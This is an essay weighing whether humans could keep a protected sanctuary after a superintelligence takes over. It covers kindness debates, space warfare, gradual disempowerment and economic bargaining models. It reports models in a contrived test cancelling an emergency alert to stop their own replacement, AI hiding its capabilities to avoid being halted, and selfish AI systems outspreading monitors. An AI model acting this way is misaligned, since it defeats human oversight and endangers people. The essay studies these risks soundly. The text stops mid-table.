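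In his reply, Soares conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying human preferences in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that an AI would satisfy them in that way. He preferred the word "pseudokindness", because an AI could care about people's preferences in some sense without being kind in any sense they would recognise. For example, it might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would come through alive and well. It might also keep a baby from growing up if it satisfied the baby's present preferences, because a baby has no particular wish to grow up.

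Soares also doubted that humans were kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to have every fish's preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could instead help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would similarly teach the aliens friendship rather than fulfil the aliens' own desires. If so, humans are not an example of minds that give weaker beings what those beings want. Soares thought an AI would have its own ideas about improvement, most of which would not leave people alive.

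Christiano thought ordinary people behaved better than this. When they try to help somebody and find that the person hates it, they usually try something else. He imagined weak aliens discussing whether the approaching humans would murder them. One alien hopes the humans will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain that the humans will have such strong opinions about alien society that their help will be as bad as murder. Christiano didn't think the second alien's certainty was reasonable. A protector can notice that people don't want to die without having a theory of what they would ideally want.

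Soares answered that the danger was more gradual, and that people might agree to every step of a long series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Another participant asked why a well-meaning human who was worried about doing this to aliens wouldn't simply leave them alone. That is very close to a sanctuary. Unlike a protector that grants people's wishes, one that guards a border and otherwise keeps out needs to know little about what they really want.

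Still, a protector that cares may find it hard not to interfere. It would see residents dying of curable diseases, parents beating their children, and perhaps a dictator taking over, and it could easily stop all of these. If it intervened, it would again be deciding what was good for people, but if it never did, residents might reasonably question whether it cared. A sanctuary needs a protector that cares enough to guard the border but also values the residents' independence, which is a narrower requirement than kindness.

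One participant raised a different objection, expecting kindness to change under reflection. A thoughtful mind might consider all the minds that could exist and see no reason to favour those that happened to be alive in 2022. It would then replace existing people with something it found more deserving, much as Baum and Owe's Difficult Question proposes. Christiano noted that a claim about what humans would want on reflection is no longer an argument about AI. If it is right, it also applies to human controllers, and one who thought about ethics for a thousand years could be more dangerous than one who never did.

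The two ended somewhat closer than they began. Soares said the discussion had moved him towards the view that an AI might keep existing humans and "warp them in some direction it prefers". He thought the argument plausibly supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this. But Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, because industry and war could kill them even if the AI cared about them slightly.

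Christiano is more convincing than Soares about survival, because it takes a lot of confidence to rule out a preference as small as a trillionth. But a preference that small might only be enough for an AI to keep people stored or simulated. Christiano suggested that at about a billionth, humans would not have to die, so a sanctuary for living people would need an AI that cares about humans roughly a thousand times more than a trillionth implies. Soares is more convincing about freedom, because many kinds of regard would lead an AI to keep humans in some form, but only some of them would lead it to leave humans as they are.

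### Pandas, parasites and edited humans

Soares and Yudkowsky's argument also appears in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their 2025 book about superintelligence. The page considers the hope that AI will preserve humans as conservationists preserve nature. Its main reply is that an AI will probably have strange desires of its own and no humanlike wish to preserve anything. Even an AI with such a wish might not be good for humans, because humans are selective about what they preserve.

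People campaign for pandas, but few have heard of the giant earwig or the gastric-brooding frog, both now extinct. Many would gladly exterminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae cause extreme pain as they eat the flesh. With good enough technology, the page suggests, people might want to redesign such parasites to anaesthetise their victims or lay their eggs in plants. An AI could find some human states of mind equally repugnant. It might then preserve humanity by breeding a version that felt no loneliness or had no music.

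An AI with a preservation drive might favor humans as people favor pandas. Humans built it, it learned from their writing, and they are probably the most interesting animals on the planet. That makes it more likely to preserve humans, but not more likely to leave them alone. It might change them, as people changed wolves, which they liked enough to keep and over many generations bred into dogs as different from wolves as pugs.

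Not all editing is bad. Most residents would presumably welcome an end to malaria, and some would accept an end to loneliness. The difference between good and bad editing is whether the residents can refuse it, and the parasites in the example can't. Human conservation does have a tradition of restraint. Rangers in large reserves generally let lions kill gazelles, although they could stop some of the killing. According to the website, nobody knows whether this tradition would survive if people had the technology to remove suffering from nature altogether. Even if it did, that would be weak evidence about what an AI would do.

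### What tests on current models can show

Researchers have started to measure how AI models weigh human interests. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a numerical value to each outcome to explain the choices. More capable models chose more consistently. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and lives in some countries far above lives in others.

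Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how 16 models from several developers acted when given access to the email of fictional companies. In some tests, a model's goal conflicted with the company's plans. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who intended to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models cancelled the emergency alert that would have brought help. Anthropic described the scenario as extremely contrived, and had given the models few other ways to avoid replacement.

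These results are unwelcome, but they are very weak evidence of how a superintelligence would treat humans. A forced choice between two outcomes can make a slight leaning look like a firm preference, and a model may not act the way it answers. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in both studies. A superintelligence would go through much more training, some of it perhaps designed by other AI systems, and would have options that no current model has.

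The tests are also too coarse to detect the slight regard for humans that Christiano and Soares disagreed about. No existing experiment could distinguish an AI that would spend a billionth of its resources on humans from one that would spend nothing. A model that let an executive die in a test to avoid being replaced might still leave Earth alone if it controlled a galaxy. Another model might put human welfare first in every test and later decide, when nobody could object, that people would be happier without their bodies.

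## Who would gain by intruding on the sanctuary or shrinking it?

One generous controller can set up a sanctuary, but there may be other controllers, with their own superintelligent AIs, who don't care about ordinary humans. These outsiders could have serious motives for interfering. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, an online post about how AI could put most power in a few hands, drew a debate on this situation. One reader imagined the kind controllers setting up "wild human life reserves" and asked what the others would gain by interfering, suggesting only entertainment or sport.

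### Why outsiders might intrude

Some would want Earth's land, energy and minerals, especially just after a takeover, when small gains could decide who wins later. The online post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes solar collectors in space that power the mining and manufacture of more collectors. Four years after this growth takes off, the collecting area is about 80 times larger, so a rival starting then would have to invest $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. A controller in such a race would be strongly tempted to use Earth's mines and factories for a few years, despite any earlier promises.

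The temptation to intrude shrinks later but may not disappear. *Convergence and compromise*, an essay on whether people with different values could share the future, suggests that very wealthy people may come to focus on whichever of their wants are hardest to satisfy. A controller with every comfort might still want more computers or monuments, and Earth would add slightly to its supply of material. It could also take Earth's sunlight without landing. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* points out that one owner can shade another's solar collectors by building closer to the Sun, and the same method could shade a planet.

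Controllers might also fear that the residents will build a superintelligence, or that someone else will hide one in the sanctuary because the other controllers have promised not to enter it. This fear is probably a better reason to inspect the sanctuary than to conquer it, since one planet is much easier to watch than the asteroid belt. But the inspectors would need access to every large computer, and whoever employed them could keep finding reasons to inspect more.

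The same post raises a concern about independent societies in general. If one in a million star systems would try an experiment that could wreck the galaxy, then about a thousand in a billion independent systems would try it. This is a reason not to let such societies multiply unchecked, but a very weak reason to abolish one closely watched sanctuary.

A rival with no interest in Earth could still threaten it to extort the protector. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all Bob's money but costs her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob believes her, paying saves him $9,000. If he refuses, pressing the button only loses Alice money, so the threat works only if Bob thinks she is committed to carrying it out. Any callous controller could make the same kind of threat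 against a sanctuary, and a protector would concede more to keep the residents alive the more it loved them.

*Convergence and compromise* adds that altruists could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat, because they may be less willing to make threats themselves. It also says it is doubtful that all the parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats. The protector could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, and a rival that believed this would have no reason to make one. But if the rival didn't believe it and carried out a threat, the residents would die.

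Other intruders would think they were doing the right thing. Those who want as many digital lives as possible might see the sanctuary as an enormous waste, but they would have little reason to fight over Earth because they could house digital people on almost any other matter in the universe. Cruelty inside the sanctuary is a more dangerous cause of conflict. Residents might farm animals or create digital minds that suffer. Outsiders could stop this only by entering or by persuading the protector to intervene, and the kindest controllers might be the most inclined to do so.

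Controllers could also ban things in the sanctuary without invading it. *Convergence and compromise* notes that a majority might outlaw something that it cares little about but a minority values highly. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to present bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which might be the best goods anyone can buy if pleasure is all that matters. Controllers might similarly forbid having children without genetic screening, and sincerely believe they had taken nothing important from anyone.

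Finally, outsiders might want the residents themselves, though hardly as workers. A commenter in the debate on power concentration sourly suggests that the most the rest of humanity could offer a few hundred "AI Lords" would be enough genetic diversity to prevent inbreeding. Outsiders would more plausibly want the residents' legal rights, such as votes or land ownership, which they could get by trade or persuasion. They could offer a longer life or virtual worlds in which magic works, both of which a reader of *Sanctuary for Humans* gives as reasons to prefer a digital existence.

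Some of these offers would be good, and a sanctuary that did not let residents accept them would be a prison. But as more people left, those who stayed would have fewer doctors and teachers, and it would be harder to justify keeping a whole planet for them.

### Would callous controllers outweigh kind ones?

One participant in the same debate argues that if a small class has immense power over billions of people who can do nothing in return, some of the powerful will be altruistic, but callousness and abuse will greatly outweigh altruism. In this commenter's view, power over a separate group corrupts most people, and most others are indifferent to the abuse. When someone raised the idea of reserves, the commenter asked why all poor people would end up in one rather than under the power of somebody less kind. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a sanctuary protects only the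 people who get into it.

Another commenter expects even kind controllers to change when kindness becomes inconvenient. The commenter says Europeans had long been fairly opposed to enslaving fellow Christians and had taken little interest in Africa, but found religious reasons to enslave Africans once colonies in the Americas needed labour. The commenter thinks that after some years or decades of supporting people they did not need, controllers would likewise find a reason to stop.

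Others replied that power need not have this effect. One argued that power distorts people's picture of the world more than their values, because subordinates flatter them and hide bad news, and that honest AI advisers would solve this problem. But this commenter also thought that altruists would have to carry out what amounted to a coup early on, before economic incentives led most other powerful people to kill or enslave almost everyone else.

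Another reply cited Norway, which was already a democracy when it started earning a lot from oil and did not become much more authoritarian. When someone objected that Congo and Nigeria were more typical, the commenter answered that neither had been a rich democracy before the oil money. The commenter counted one success out of one among countries that had been, but admitted that this was a tiny sample and that oil provides far less than all of Norway's income.

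Neither historical comparison fits very well. Colonists enslaved people for their labour, which a controller with robots would not need, although it might still want their land. Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to work and to serve in its army. Also, the winners of a struggle over superintelligence may be those willing to do things that kinder rivals refused to do.

The balance between kind and callous controllers may matter less than the debate suggests. Ten indifferent controllers with nothing to gain would leave the sanctuary alone, but one with a strong motive might destroy it. The outcome depends on how many resources each side would use and how effective they are.

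### A contest over the sanctuary

A simple model can illustrate this with invented numbers. An attacker values taking the sanctuary at V, and the protector values keeping it at W, both measured in the resources they would give up for it. The attacker spends effort a and the protector spends effort d. The attacker's chance of success is

a ÷ (a + m·d)

Here m is the advantage of defence. If m is 10, one unit of defence offsets ten units of attack.

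Each side adds effort until another unit would bring it only one more unit of expected benefit. For the attacker, this happens when V·m·d ÷ (a + m·d)² = 1. For the protector, it happens when W·m·a ÷ (a + m·d)² = 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives a ÷ d = V ÷ W, so the two sides spend in proportion to how much they value the sanctuary. The attacker's chance in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its effort, is therefore

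V ÷ (V + m·W)

| Situation | V | W | m | Attacker's effort | Protector's effort | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage to defence | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Strong advantage to defence | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 29% |
| No advantage, and protector can spend only 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 89% |
| Strong advantage, and protector can spend only 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 65% |
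| Attacker only slightly interested | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 9% |

Neither side's total wealth appears in the formula. A protector that owned a galaxy would still lose four times in five if the attacker valued the sanctuary four times as much and defence had no advantage. Greater wealth would help if it made the protector willing to spend more, which would raise W. It also matters when the protector can't pay for all the defence it wants, as in the rows with a spending limit. Still, a weak attacker that values the sanctuary highly may be more dangerous than a strong one with little interest in it.

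Even a tenfold advantage for defence does not make the sanctuary safe. If the attacker had a 29% chance of winning each of two separate contests, the sanctuary would have about an even chance of losing at least one. With V at 4 and W at 1, defence would need a 396-fold advantage to bring the attacker's chance in a single contest down to 1%.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts only the attacker's effort as a loss, whereas in practice other controllers might also punish the attacker. In the second row, the attacker expects a net gain of 0.33, so a guaranteed penalty above that would deter it if the protector kept up its defensive effort. In the first row, the penalty would have to exceed 2.56.

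A miner's V falls as it finds minerals elsewhere, but an extortionist's V rises with W, because a protector that cares more about the residents will pay more. If V equals W, then however much the protector values the residents, the attacker's chance is 1 ÷ (1 + m), which is 50% when defence has no advantage.

### Does advanced technology favour attack or defence?

The most detailed argument for defence concerns wars between galaxies. In a 2025 essay, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge concludes that the defender has a strong advantage if both sides are equally capable and prepared. Rob Wiblin explains why in *War in space*. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so attackers there would see where a target in our galaxy was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. A missile could steer, but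 at 90% of the speed of light it would give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and a slight push would make it miss.

Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that invading ships must carry fuel to brake to a stop, which makes them much heavier to launch. While braking, they must point their exhaust at the enemy, probably for thousands of years.

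*3 stages of competition for the long term future* offers the opinion that defence has an advantage of about five to one, and perhaps twenty to one, between two neighbouring stars that are each surrounded by solar collectors. At five to one, a defender could use a fifth of its star's output to hold off an attacker using the entire output of the other star. *Resilience via fragmented power*, another online piece, says it is "by no means clear" that a society controlling a solar system would have such an advantage.

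Even if these estimates are right, people in a sanctuary on Earth would have little reason to feel safe. Much of the defender's advantage comes from distance, and the controllers may all be in one solar system. If someone fired Wiblin's missile from as far away as the Sun, light from the launch would reach Earth less than a minute before the missile did. Defenders also benefit from scattering their people and machines and moving them unpredictably, but Earth's residents would all be on one planet with a known orbit, which Wiblin describes as a maximally vulnerable position.

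Millidge's earlier essay, *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), covers this case and calls planets "a deathtrap". An attacker could paint a large rock black and send it towards Earth, and the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was only about 10 km across. Space habitats would be safer because they are small and can move. Wars in space would tend towards annihilation because destroying an enemy is much easier than occupying its territory. But Millidge considers such wars unlikely, since the solar system has more than enough material for everyone for centuries. That is a good argument about attackers who want material, but it does not apply to extortionists.

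According to a summary of *Colder wars* (Branwen, 2009), a surprise attack in space might leave no chance to strike back, and its source might be unknown. If a rock hit the sanctuary, a protector with five rivals might not know which one to punish. A network of sensors across the solar system would help, but the protector would have to build it before anyone attacked.

Human bodies are another weakness. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that attackers could give everyone cancer by spraying radiation over a large area, but would have to destroy an AI's whole swarm of collectors to defeat it. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance (pt 1)* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the "asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", which he thinks future technology could conceivably shift in favour of defence. The protector's machines might therefore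 survive a war that killed everyone they guarded.

The advantage of defence thus depends on what the attacker wants. It is probably large if the attacker wants to occupy Earth, because they have to land there and hold it within reach of the protector's weapons. But an attacker who only wants to kill the residents may have a clear advantage over the defender. Killing them would yield no extra energy, but an attacker might do it out of hatred for humans or to hurt the protector. Millidge treats ideological hatred as an exception even to the argument that wars between galaxies aren't worth fighting.

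Some writers doubt that new technology changes the balance between offense and defense much. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears of a massive upset to past predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short. But in the discussion under *The offense-defense balance rarely changes*, one reader objects that people can only look back on a history in which civilisation survived. Another thinks invasive species and new pathogens are better comparisons than past weapons. The second objection is especially strong for a sanctuary, because its residents would be more like a native species facing a far superior competitor than a state whose neighbour has better guns.

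Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that countries wrongly believe attackers have the advantage in orbit, and that this belief is fuelling an arms race. Controllers who made the same mistake might strike first out of fear, even if none of them wanted Earth.

### Shrinking the sanctuary without an attack

A strong defence would not stop outsiders who intruded on the sanctuary or shrank it without attacking. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose their influence without any AI plotting to take it. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so the economy is mostly humans making things for other humans. If AI does the work, people lose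 their wages and most of their influence over what the economy produces.

Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay rich but have a shrinking share of wealth and decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a sanctuary's residents are promised an allowance that grows by 2% a year, and they always receive it, but the price of the energy and fertiliser they import rises by 10% a year. The amount they can buy halves about every nine years. After fifty years, the allowance is 2.7 times as large but buys only 2% as much.

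Owning territory gives residents some protection against this. Nobody can outbid them for their own farms and power stations unless they decide to sell. They are still vulnerable if they rely on imports such as medicines or spare parts. Kulveit and colleagues warn that markets might stop producing resource-intensive goods for humans once humans are a small share of customers. Virtual entertainment and pleasure drugs could still be plentiful.

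A commenter in the debate on power concentration imagines where this might lead. As supplies get worse, people lose hope and have fewer children. Kind controllers offer them artificial bliss, sincerely believing it will relieve their suffering. Those who accept need very little, so producers make fewer ordinary goods, and life gets harder for those who refuse. Some riot, and the controllers use this to justify repression. At every step, the controllers are at least nominally just using their own property or defending themselves.

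Outsiders could also rewrite the sanctuary's rules. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect on other governments, so that elections could continue while voters had little influence over the results. AI systems might also write laws too complicated for humans to understand. Residents would then need an AI to explain their own charter, and they might have to get that AI from one of the controllers.

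*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* groups the present limits on power into three kinds: formal ones such as courts and elections, the wide distribution of money and military force, and people's access to accurate information. Losing any one of these makes the others easier to remove. Residents of a sanctuary would start without the money or the weapons, so unless they found other leverage, their legal rights would depend on the controllers' willingness to enforce them.

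Culture would not make up for this loss. Kulveit and colleagues note that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with wider audiences and better tools for making art, yet have little influence within modern states. A sanctuary's culture could likewise flourish while its residents had no say over essentials such as their water supply.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual decline like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters less here, because the sanctuary scenario begins after superintelligence exists. A bigger difference is that the protector never needed the residents. It guards them because it cares about them, so their uselessness gives it no new reason to stop.

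The argument applies much better to a protector under pressure from rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions that keep humans involved to lose out eventually to those that don't, and a government or company that kept supplying a sanctuary could also fall behind. A protector with no serious rivals could raise the allowance in line with prices and veto changes to the charter, but one with several would have to decide when a confrontation was justified. A missile attack would plainly justify one, but a higher fertiliser price or a new inspection rule might never seem to.

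## Could the people inside bargain for their safety?

Residents who could not count on anyone's kindness might still try to secure their safety by offering the controllers something in return. The usual argument for this starts from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries. Freedonia takes six hours to make 10 hot dogs and four hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes ten hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both end up with the same food, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

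The saving comes from opportunity cost, which is what a producer gives up to make something. In the time Freedonia takes to make one hot dog, it could have made two and a quarter buns. Sylvania could have made only one and a half, so it gives up fewer buns per hot dog, even though it makes hot dogs more slowly.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but points out that it assumes both populations are fixed. Freedonia saves one hour by trading. If it could copy its workers the way people copy software, it could remove the Sylvanians and put the copies in their kitchens, where 45 hours of work would produce 75 hot dogs instead of 45. Comparative advantage shows that Freedonia does better by trading with Sylvania than by ignoring it, but leaves open whether taking Sylvania's land would be better still. Yudkowsky's real-world example is horses, many of which went to glue factories after cars arrived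 because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

He also compares buying Earth's sunlight from a superintelligence to selling Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault would have to want the cookie and be unable to get one for less. Humans would likewise have to use the sunlight to make something the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make from the same sunlight itself.

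Bargaining is so difficult because AI systems can be copied. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant, Betty, $300 to spend an hour on it, because half an hour of legal work is worth $500. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI systems, unlike Alice, can copy themselves and work in parallel. If Alice could run a copy of herself for $100 an hour, the copy would finish the tax return for $50, and Betty would have to charge less than that for an hour's work. As computers got cheaper, Betty's fee could fall below what she needs to live on.

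### What a superintelligence would lose by stealing

Thompson (2026) is more hopeful. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. Thompson works through four cases, each with humans in a weaker position than the last.

At first, humans have a government strong enough to punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity. The AI would gain more from stealing than from trading if nobody responded, but less if the government punished it. The threat of punishment is credible only if punishing the theft would hurt humans less than tolerating it, and in that case the AI trades.

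In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, humans move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The AI may therefore take only part of the zinc each year and leave enough to keep people from fleeing.

The third case removes the rivals, so humans are trapped. Thompson argues that they might still avoid ruin, using an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A ruler with a secure monopoly on theft has an interest in how much its subjects produce, because it will be taking a share for years to come. Suppose the AI gets S by stealing everything in the first year and s in each later year, when people have little reason to work. If it taxes them instead, it gets T every year. Let δ be the value it places on next year's income compared with this year's. It prefers to tax if

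δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, δ must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be very patient, and warns that deliberately building short-sighted AI could backfire for this reason.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans then produce just enough for themselves and refuse to make more unless the AI pays in advance. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so it pays if it is reasonably patient. Thompson adapts this from research on how people in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits.

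All four cases assume that humans have something the AI wants, and the last three assume that it needs them to go on making it. Suppose the AI could seize the zinc works and run them with its own machines, producing 60 a year instead of the 10 it would get from demoralised humans. Taxing the humans would still bring in 40 a year. The AI would do as well by taxing them only if δ were at least 1.5, but δ is always less than 1, so it would do better by evicting them however patient it was. A more patient AI would have even more reason to evict them, because it would care more about the extra 20 it would collect every year afterwards.

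Thompson defends the assumption in a footnote about comparative advantage, suggesting that a superintelligence would have better uses for its processing power than making zinc. Having better uses is much less likely to stop it from making zinc if it can build more processors. Thompson grants that a self-sufficient AI is a different case. It would have little reason to steal, but its pollution could do enormous harm. Thompson suggests that humans might bribe it to pollute less, though they would need to have something it wanted.

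Being able to flee could help even people who produce nothing, if a rival controller cared about them. But it would not protect their land, because the controller they left would lose nothing when they went. Where Thompson's argument holds, it protects people as a source of income. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, and expects a patient owner to provide healthcare and education if these increased output. That reasoning does not extend to people who are too old to work or would rather not, whom a sanctuary is supposed to protect.

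### When humans are no longer useful

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what happens as AI stops needing people. Mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners, and Mohseni measures the benefit to humans against how well off they were before AI. But bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would be left with if bargaining failed. If an AI can take land and energy from people who refuse its terms, they may sensibly accept a peaceful deal that leaves them worse off than if AI had never existed.

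In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Human welfare from a given share is 1 − e^(−s × share), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1, so their welfare, b, is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI raises s, so humans can be equally well off with a smaller share, x. If s is 10, for example, x is 0.1.

How much the AI needs humans depends on its independence, θ, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without their help. An AI with no regard for humans will pay them at most what their help adds, which is 1 − θ. Both sides can therefore be better off than without each other only if

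x < 1 − θ

If x is 0.1, human help must account for more than a tenth of the AI's output. The share needed to keep the human workforce going must also be less than 1 − θ. The AI's capability doesn't affect the first condition, because as the AI becomes more capable, its gain from human help and its output without that help grow in the same proportion.

Comparative advantage is therefore not enough. It means that humans add something, so θ is below 1, but they must add more than it takes to keep them living as well as before. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks well-paid human jobs could survive because the amount of AI is limited. But, as Mohseni notes, Smith makes an exception if energy can be turned into more computing, because it might then be profitable to starve humans and use their energy for that.

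Humans also have leverage if they can do damage. Let γ be the loss the AI would suffer if bargaining failed, as a fraction of everything it could produce. A deal that keeps humans as well off as before is then possible only if

x < 1 − θ + γ

For a fully independent AI, this becomes x < γ. If x is 0.1, people would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. Their ability to do damage would also need to grow as fast as the AI's capability, or γ would shrink towards zero.

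Even if a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have if bargaining broke down, whichever is more. Suppose it takes 5% of resources to keep people working, and a breakdown would leave them with half their former welfare. With s at 10, they end up with 0.393, or 62% of their pre-AI welfare, even if the AI can produce nothing without them. Competition between AI systems for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ.

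Mohseni also traces a hypothetical path where the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all grow together. On this path, humans fall below their old standard of living when the AI can still produce only about a third of its full output without human help. If the path is at all realistic, humans would lose out long before they became useless to the AI.

Some very unequal partnerships do last. Cells have kept their mitochondria, the structures that supply most of their energy, for well over a billion years. Mohseni replies that in these partnerships the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done for it. Domestic animals, whose breeding people control, survive on their owners' terms, which people hoping for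 a partnership with AI want to avoid.

### How much would the AI have to care?

Once leverage has gone, only the AI's own regard for humans can keep them as well off as before. Mohseni represents this by α, the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI places on human welfare, with the remaining 1 − α on its own goal. If κ is the amount of its goal that it can achieve with one unit of resources, leaving humans a share x loses it κx. In return, humans get welfare b. The AI considers this worthwhile only if

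αb > (1 − α)κx

which means that

α > κx ÷ (κx + b)

With b at 0.632 and x at 0.1, α must be above 0.61 when κ is 10, and above 0.994 when κ is 1,000. These are lower bounds. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the thresholds are 0.73 and 0.996.

The exact numbers matter less than the direction. Mohseni cautions that any particular α depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The need for nearly perfect alignment also depends on the AI having what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI compared with their value to humans. If κ and s both rose to 1,000, x would fall to 0.001 and the bound would be 0.61 again. This has limits, because better technology can reduce the land and energy a person needs only so far.

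An AI may also care about a measure of human welfare instead of the welfare itself. Suppose α is 0.994, but only a tenth of the measure reflects people's actual welfare and the rest never changes. The AI would bargain as if α were 0.94, which is too low when κ is 1,000.

### Bargaining before it is too late

If humans lose their leverage as AI improves, the obvious time to negotiate is while they still have it. But this runs into a commitment problem, because a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. The other party may therefore prefer to stop it now.

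Mohseni models bargaining between humans and AI in two periods. After the first, humans can halt the move to a more capable and independent AI and keep the deal they have. They halt if they expect a worse deal later, even when continuing under some other division would have made both sides better off. If the AI could bind itself to such a division in advance, humans would never halt when both sides stood to gain from continuing. That commitment would have to hold even though the AI might later outthink whoever enforced it.

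A moderately aligned AI can make the problem worse. In one of Mohseni's worked examples, humans wastefully halt progress in 65% of the possible later situations if the AI's alignment, α, is 0. This rises to 86% if α is 0.8, because a kinder AI gives them a better first deal, so they have more to lose by going on. It falls to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. The percentages depend on the numbers Mohseni chose, but they illustrate how people could be right to refuse further progress even under an AI that treats them well.

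To use this power, humans must know when to halt, and a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities if revealing them would get it stopped. Mohseni finds that under certain conditions every highly capable AI hides its abilities, including the aligned ones. These conditions include that people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that the AI's chance of getting caught is low enough. People who planned to demand guarantees for a sanctuary just before AI became independent might therefore miss the moment.

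### Selfish copies and rival suppliers

So far humanity and the AI have each been a single party. In practice there may be many AI systems, some more generous than others, and those that keep more resources for themselves may spread faster. Suppose generous systems leave humans a share x and selfish ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a selfish system with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Selfish systems spread if

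σq < x

If x is 0.1, monitors that catch half the selfish systems must take more than a fifth of the resources of each system they catch. If they take 30%, the average penalty is 0.15, which is enough to deter selfishness. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, fewer of them do their job as selfishness spreads. Once a third of the systems are selfish, the penalty no longer deters the others, and the rest of the population becomes selfish too.

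One generous AI may not solve this. Mohseni notes that when several AI systems care about humans, each would prefer that another provide for them. If each system's growth depends on how much it keeps, a single system that cares too little can eventually reduce the human share to x or below.

Humans can also undercut one another. If several identical groups of people can supply something an AI needs, it buys from the cheapest, and competition drives the price down until each group is no better off than it would be without a deal. This happens however badly the AI needs the supply. Residents could avoid it by selling only through one organisation, as workers do through a trade union, but every member would be tempted to make a separate deal.

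A small group that controls something irreplaceable does much better. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the supply of computing. This group stays as well off as before even if the AI has no regard for it and could produce 92% of its output alone. For everyone else to stay as well off, the AI's regard for them (α) must already be 0.81 when the AI is half independent. Most of this difference comes from assuming that the majority have less bargaining power and would suffer more in a conflict. The example also fits a world in which the owners of chip factories keep their leverage and everyone else depends on the owners' goodwill.

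### One planet among the AI's possessions

Mohseni does not discuss reserves, but the same conditions can be applied to one. Suppose the sanctuary is Earth and an AI with no regard for humans controls everything else in the solar system. Let x be Earth's share of the Sun's output, about 4.5 × 10^-10. The AI would then leave Earth alone if taking it meant losing more than that fraction of everything the AI could produce.

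The table extends this to earlier stages, when Earth is a larger part of what the AI controls. The last column uses the condition for selfish systems and assumes monitors catch one in ten.

| Stage | Earth's share of resources | Loss needed to deter the AI from taking Earth | Share of a selfish system's resources that monitors must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth is half of everything | 0.5 | Over 50% of output | Over 500%, which is impossible |
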